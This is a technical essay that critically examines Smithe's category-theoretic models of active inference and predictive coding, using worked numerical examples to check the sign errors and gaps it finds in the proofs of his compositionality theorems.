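Despite its title, the second paper covers only inference within a single system, and again leaves action for later. Smithe's main treatment of action from this period is *Polynomial Life*, which he submitted to a 2021 conference. In that paper, a system acts by changing its configuration. The system contains a model of everything it might experience, including its own configurations. It samples a configuration from the model's predictions, adopts it, observes what happens, and updates its beliefs.

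The eye's possible experiences are "open and bright", "open and dark" and "shut". If the model assigns them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the eye opens with probability 0.8. An *active inference doctrine* turns such models into dynamical systems on the same interface, consistently with the wiring between interfaces. Smithe gives the example of a corporation, whose model one could build from the models of its employees.

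The model represents goals as firm priors, as in the temperature example from Smithe's 2021 talk. Suppose the system expects 20 degrees, and its thermometer, which has a standard error of 3 degrees, reads 26. If the prior has a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the system's estimate moves to 23, but if the standard deviation is 1 degree, the estimate moves only to 20.6. Most of the mismatch then remains, and the system can reduce it only by going somewhere cooler. Smithe warns against making the prior infinitely firm, because the system would stop updating its beliefs and its actions would no longer depend on the actual temperature.

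Smithe calls it "straightforward to show" that such a system will try to stay in the acceptable range, but doesn't give the derivation. I think sampling from predicted configurations isn't enough, because the model must also predict which configurations lead to a tolerable temperature. The example doesn't show how it would learn this. He sketches two extensions. In one, cells that each expect a certain concentration of a signalling molecule arrange themselves into a pattern. In the other, a system navigates because it firmly expects to be at its destination, and he suggests that searching for a proof is navigation of this kind. He describes the whole paper as work in progress and defers the main proofs.

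### Models with controllers

*Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024) gives action a separate mechanism by splitting an agent into a generative model and a controller. The model takes in actions and predicts observations, which reverses the roles in *Polynomial Life*, where inputs were sensations and configurations were actions. The controller takes in observations, updates a belief about the model's state, and chooses actions. The two interfaces fit together exactly, so the pair can run without outside input, and the agent can use the pair to predict the consequences of its actions. In active inference the controller should choose actions that minimise expected free energy, but the formal definition allows any controller.

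Smithe wants to model an agent that changes what it can do and sense, for example by getting on a bicycle or starting to drive a car. Polynomial interfaces help because they let the available actions vary with the situation. They can also describe software, such as a calculator with addition, multiplication, negation and constants. Its polynomial is 2y² + y + R, where each exponent is the number of arguments an operation takes and R is the set of real numbers, each of which is a constant. Smithe also sketches agents that manage other agents and agents that revise their own structure.

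He presents the framework as a step towards safe artificial agents, for two reasons. A policy becomes a sequence in which each action must be available after the one before, so a computer can check it much as it checks the types in a program. One can also state goals and constraints as logical formulas, and permit an agent to pursue a goal only once there is a certificate of safety. Here he cites Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research funding agency ARIA that seeks proofs that a controller combined with a model of the world meets its specification.

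The type check is the weaker of the two safeguards, because an action can be available and still do harm. A proof about the agent's model could rule out more, but it would apply to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. Smithe notes that the model may be quite different from the process that generates the agent's observations. The paper contains no worked example of a verified agent. Smithe published it as an extended abstract and promised a full version soon, but none appears to have come out by December 2026.

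## Do the two neuroscience models do what the second paper says?

In the usual models of predictive coding, one group of neurons in the sensory cortex represents the current prediction and another represents the prediction error, the difference between the prediction and the incoming signal. Smithe recounts in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* that neuroscientists first built such models for vision, partly to explain why neural activity can fall as a signal becomes less surprising. Rao and Ballard proposed a hierarchical version in 1999. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) describes the causes inferred at one level as having a prior centred on what the level above predicts.

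Smithe cites *Canonical microcircuits for predictive coding*, a 2012 paper by Bastos and colleagues, for the circuits, and draws on a tutorial by Rafal Bogacz for the algorithm. He writes that such circuit models "arise precisely in this way", meaning as the output of a doctrine. His two examples are the Laplace doctrine, which adjusts beliefs, and the Hebb-Laplace doctrine, which also learns the weights that generate predictions.

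### From free energy to prediction errors

A Gaussian channel c returns a normal distribution whose mean μ(x) depends on the cause x. With one dimension and a fixed variance s, its log-density is

ln c(y|x) = −(y − μ(x))² / 2s − ½ ln(2πs)

(The paper prints a plus sign before the squared error, which would make bad predictions more probable than good ones. Its update rule has the right sign.) The energy of a cause x and an observation y is

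E(x, y) = −ln c(y|x) − ln π(x)

and free energy is the average energy under the guess q, minus the entropy of q. The Laplace approximation simplifies this when q is a narrow normal distribution with mean m and variance v:

1. Near m, replace the energy by a quadratic. Its average is then about E(m, y) + ½vE″, where E″ is the second derivative of the energy with respect to x, taken at m.
2. The entropy of q is ½ ln(2πev), so the terms that involve v are ½vE″ − ½ ln v. These are smallest when v = 1/E″.
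3. Substitute this v. The free energy is then E(m, y), minus the entropy, plus ½.

In several dimensions, E″ becomes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and the covariance of q is the inverse of that matrix. Smithe leaves out the final ½ (one half per dimension), which changes the value by a constant and doesn't affect its slope.

That leaves the mean, which the Laplace doctrine stores as the system's state and moves downhill on the energy. If the prior has mean p and variance r, and the learning rate is λ, each step is

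m ← m + λ · μ′(m) · (y − μ(m))/s − λ · (m − p)/r

The first error is the difference between the observation and the prediction, and the second is the difference between the belief and the prior. Each difference is divided by its variance, so a more precise source has more weight.

Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, y is x plus noise of variance 1, and the observation is 2. With a learning rate of λ = 0.1, the rule becomes m ← 0.8m + 0.2. Starting from 0, the mean goes to 0.2, 0.36 and 0.488, and approaches 1. The second derivative of the energy is 2, so the variance is 0.5. The mean of 1 and variance of 0.5 are exact, even though that variance is not very narrow, because the energy is quadratic when μ is affine (a straight line) and the noise is fixed. With a learning rate of λ = 1, however, the mean alternates between 0 and 2 and never converges.

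Curved channels cause more trouble. Let y be x² plus noise of variance 1, with the same prior and the same observation. The second derivative of the energy is then 6m² − 3. At m = 0 it is −3, so under the doctrine the system would have to output a normal distribution with variance −1/3, which does not exist. The definition therefore gives no system for this channel, although the paper's category includes the channel.

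When started at m = 1, the rule avoids that region and settles at 1.22. This is the minimum of the energy but not of the approximated free energy, whose slope there is 1.22. The difference comes from the entropy, which depends on m through the variance. In proving that the rule descends the free energy, Smithe treats the entropy as independent of m, which is true for affine channels with fixed noise but not in general. Including the entropy would make this example worse, because the mean would drift down towards 0.71, where the variance becomes infinite. Ignoring the entropy is sensible in practice, but the rule then descends only the energy.

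### Two layers in a chain

Theorem 4.21 states that the Laplace doctrine is a strict monoidal functor, so it should preserve joining both in a chain and side by side, with equality rather than equivalence. To prove this for chains, Smithe computes the gradient of a two-layer game's summed loss and compares the resulting update with that of the joined systems.

We can test this by adding a second layer, d, to the affine example, whose channel from x to y we call c. In d, z is y plus noise of variance 1. Only z is observed, and it equals 3. The exact posterior means are 2 for y and 1 for x.

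In the joined systems, layer d receives the pushed-forward prior on y, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Its mean m_y changes at each step by

λ · [(3 − m_y) − m_y/2]

which is zero at m_y = 2. Layer c receives values of y drawn from d's posterior. On average, its mean m_x changes by

λ · [(m_y − m_x) − m_x]

which is zero at m_x = 1. Both layers reach the exact answer.

The summed loss, leaving out terms that do not depend on the means, is

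½(3 − m_y)² + ¼m_y² + ½(m_y − m_x)² + ½m_x²

The first two terms belong to d and the last two to c. But m_y also appears in c's loss, because c is scored on the values that d sends it. The gradient in the proof omits this dependence. When it is included, the slope is zero when 2.5m_y − m_x = 3 and m_x = m_y/2, so descent on the summed loss settles at m_y = 1.5 and m_x = 0.75.

So the joined systems do not descend the summed loss, and this makes them more accurate. Because of the surplus described earlier, the summed loss here counts the prior on y twice. Removing the extra term, ¼m_y², leaves the energy of the whole chain, which is lowest at the exact means.

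The second gap in the proof is that it equates the average of c's update, a single number, with the distribution of that update. Gradient descent would use the average, but the joined system draws a new y at each step, so with λ = 0.1, m_x keeps fluctuating around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.14.

Another problem arises before any gradient is taken. Together, the two layers form a single Gaussian channel, in which z is x plus noise of variance 2. Applying the Laplace doctrine directly to this channel gives a system whose state is one number, but joining the systems for the two layers gives one whose state is two numbers. A functor must assign equivalent systems to equal channels, and no relabelling makes these two systems equivalent. Lemma 4.22, which turns channels into games, does not account for this.

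| Method | Average mean of y | Average mean of x | Reported variance of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Joined Laplace systems | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Descent on the summed loss | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| One Laplace system for the merged channel | none | 1 | 0.67 |

The half of the theorem about parallel systems fails because, as before, these systems lose the correlations in their prior. Take two causes with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, each observed with noise of variance 1, and let the observations be 2 and 0. A single Laplace system for the pair settles at the exact posterior means, 0.81 and 0.48, whereas two parallel systems settle at 1 and 0.

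A weaker result holds if one applies the doctrine to a *list* of layers instead of to the channel they jointly compute, and defines the system for the list as the joined systems. If every layer is affine with fixed noise and the learning rates are small enough, each layer's mean then converges on average to the exact posterior mean, however long the chain is. This follows from the first paper's theorem on inverting chains, because in an affine model the posterior mean of x is an affine function of y, so averaging over y introduces no error. The order in which one joins the layers does not matter either, so the bracketing problem of the previous section does not arise. This is because what a layer sends back has a mean set by its state and a fixed variance, and so does not depend on the value just received.

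The variances are less reliable. Layer c computes a variance of 0.5 around its own state, which leaves out the uncertainty about y. In a chain of ten such layers, the exact variance of x would be 0.91, but the computed one would still be 0.5.

With curved layers, even the means are no longer guaranteed. A normal prior passed through a curved function is generally no longer normal, and the next layer's update rule works only with normal priors. Smithe remarks that Gaussian channels are not closed under composition, but he states the theorem for the whole category that they generate. To run such a chain, a modeller would have to approximate the prior again at every layer.

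### Learning the weights

The Laplace doctrine leaves the forward channels fixed. The Hebb-Laplace doctrine uses channels of the form

y = θ · h(x) + noise

where h is a fixed differentiable function and θ is a matrix of weights. The system's state now contains both the weights and the posterior mean. (The paper makes θ a square matrix on the space of x, but h(x) lies in the space of y, so the formula works only if the two have the same dimension.)

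The name refers to Hebbian learning, in which the connection between two neurons changes according to the correlation of their activity. Smithe interprets h(x) as firing rates and the prediction error as synaptic input, so that the weight change is a product of two signals available at the connection. For noise of variance s, the paper's rule for one dimension is

θ ← θ − λ · (y − θh(m))/s · h(m)

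The minus sign should be a plus. For example, if h(x) = x, θ = 1, m = 1, y = 2, the noise variance is 1 and λ = 0.1, then the prediction is 1 and the error is 1. The printed rule lowers the weight to 0.9, which raises the error to 1.1. With a plus sign, the rule raises the weight to 1.1, which lowers the error to 0.9. The mistake comes from the derivative in the paper's proof. *Sheaf Cohomology of Linear Predictive Coding Networks* (Seely, 2025) gives the derivative for linear networks with the correct sign.

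Even with the sign corrected, the rule does not descend the free energy, because it omits the dependence of the posterior's entropy on θ. This dependence exists even for affine channels with fixed noise, since a larger weight makes each observation more informative about x. In the example, the posterior variance is 1/(1 + θ²), and including the dependence would move the weight to 1.05 instead of 1.1.

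This difference becomes serious over many steps. If the observation stays at 2 and the prior on x still has mean 0 and variance 1, the model assigns y a total variance of 1 + θ². The observation is most probable when 1 + θ² = 4, which gives a weight of about 1.73. Under the corrected Hebb-Laplace rule, the weight passes this value and keeps growing, though ever more slowly, because a larger weight with a smaller inferred cause always gives a slightly lower energy. The entropy term would stop the growth at 1.73. Without it, a modeller has to cap the weights or penalise large ones.

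### The doctrines in Smithe's thesis

In his thesis, Smithe rebuilds both doctrines with copy-composition, so the posterior for the two-layer example covers both x and y. He requires this posterior to have no correlations between variables, a "mean field" assumption he needs for inversions to compose. The chain's energy no longer double-counts the prior on y and is lowest at the exact means. However, the mean-field posterior gives each variable a variance of 0.5 instead of the exact 0.67, and it leaves out the exact correlation of 0.5 between x and y.

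Smithe is more open in the thesis about what the doctrines fail to preserve. He treats the Laplacian free energy as a lax loss and acknowledges that the inference systems do not preserve identities. The Laplace inversion of an identity channel returns the system's stored state, when it should return the incoming value. Smithe says that the schemes in the neuroscience literature have the same feature. But his general definition requires a doctrine to preserve identities up to equivalence, so his two main examples satisfy only the part about composition. His earlier sketch of the Laplace doctrine, in *Open Dynamical Systems as Coalgebras for Polynomial Functors*, used a target category with no identities.

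The thesis's construction works only if every composition is a copy-composition, even where the thesis elsewhere uses the ordinary kind. Smithe describes resolving this as ongoing work. The update for a chain still omits the effect of d's mean on c's loss, and the weight rule still has the wrong sign. Synapses change more slowly than neural activity, but the thesis gives weights and beliefs a single learning rate, which Smithe calls "notably suboptimal". The second paper allowed two rates. In his closing chapter, Smithe says the extra variables needed for copy-composition add "substantial complexity that is never repaid".

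### How close are the systems to brain circuits?

Like predictive coding circuits, the Laplace systems compute precision-weighted errors and use them to correct beliefs. *Perceptual multistability* (2025) gives essentially the same account of the standard theory, in which neural dynamics descend a free energy that, under Gaussian assumptions, reduces to a sum of squared weighted errors.

The messages between layers are different, however. In the network that Seely describes, each layer's activity appears in two errors, one against the prediction it receives and one against the layer it predicts. Each prediction is computed from the neighbouring layer's current activity. In the second paper's Laplace doctrine, a layer's forward output does not depend on its state. Layer d receives the prior on x pushed through c, not c's current estimate of x.

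Both schemes reach the exact means in the two-layer example, but their estimates of y would differ if an experimenter held the estimate of x at 4. The standard scheme's estimate would settle at 3.5, halfway between the prediction 4 and the observation 3, while Smithe's would stay at 2. Top-down influence of this kind is central to predictive coding, so the claim that the circuit models arise "precisely" from the doctrine is too strong.

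Neither *Compositional Active Inference* paper reports a simulation or compares its systems with neural data. The second leaves the biological plausibility of its composed systems to future work. Smithe's thesis separately covers networks of neurons described by their firing rates, but he acknowledges that he did not connect the doctrines to this work.

Seely does report simulations, using a different mathematical tool, the sheaf. Here, a sheaf assigns a space of activity to each node of a network and a space of prediction errors to each connection, with maps between them. Sheaves allow feedback loops, which chains of lenses do not cover, and separate the errors that inference can remove from those it cannot. Seely trained a ten-layer linear network with feedback between neighbouring layers to reproduce its input. The feedback weights determined how far a signal had rotated when it returned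 to its starting layer. After 1,000 training steps, only networks with a rotation below 0.4 radians had a validation error of 0.001 or less. All the weight matrices started at the same size, so the slow learning came from loops in which the returning signal conflicted with the original. A guarantee about each layer separately would not reveal this conflict.

*Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (Spivak, 2026) constructs a functor from networks of adjustable components to discrete dynamical systems on polynomial interfaces. For a neural network, the functor gives ordinary gradient descent, with backpropagation as the backward pass. This bears on the missing term in Theorem 4.21, although the paper is not about predictive coding. Spivak's components exchange derivatives, so each one receives information about how its output affects losses elsewhere. In Smithe's model, the layers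 exchange priors and inferred values, and d receives no information about how c's loss depends on y. Gradient descent can therefore be compositional if the messages carry the derivatives it needs.

A third approach compares the brain's model with its environment. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) treats both as systems with hidden states and compares them by whether they produce the same observations over time. Two systems can produce the same observations with quite different internal states, so a brain could predict its inputs well without reproducing the structure of what causes them. Proponents of predictive processing, by contrast, often suggest that the model comes to copy the environment's structure.
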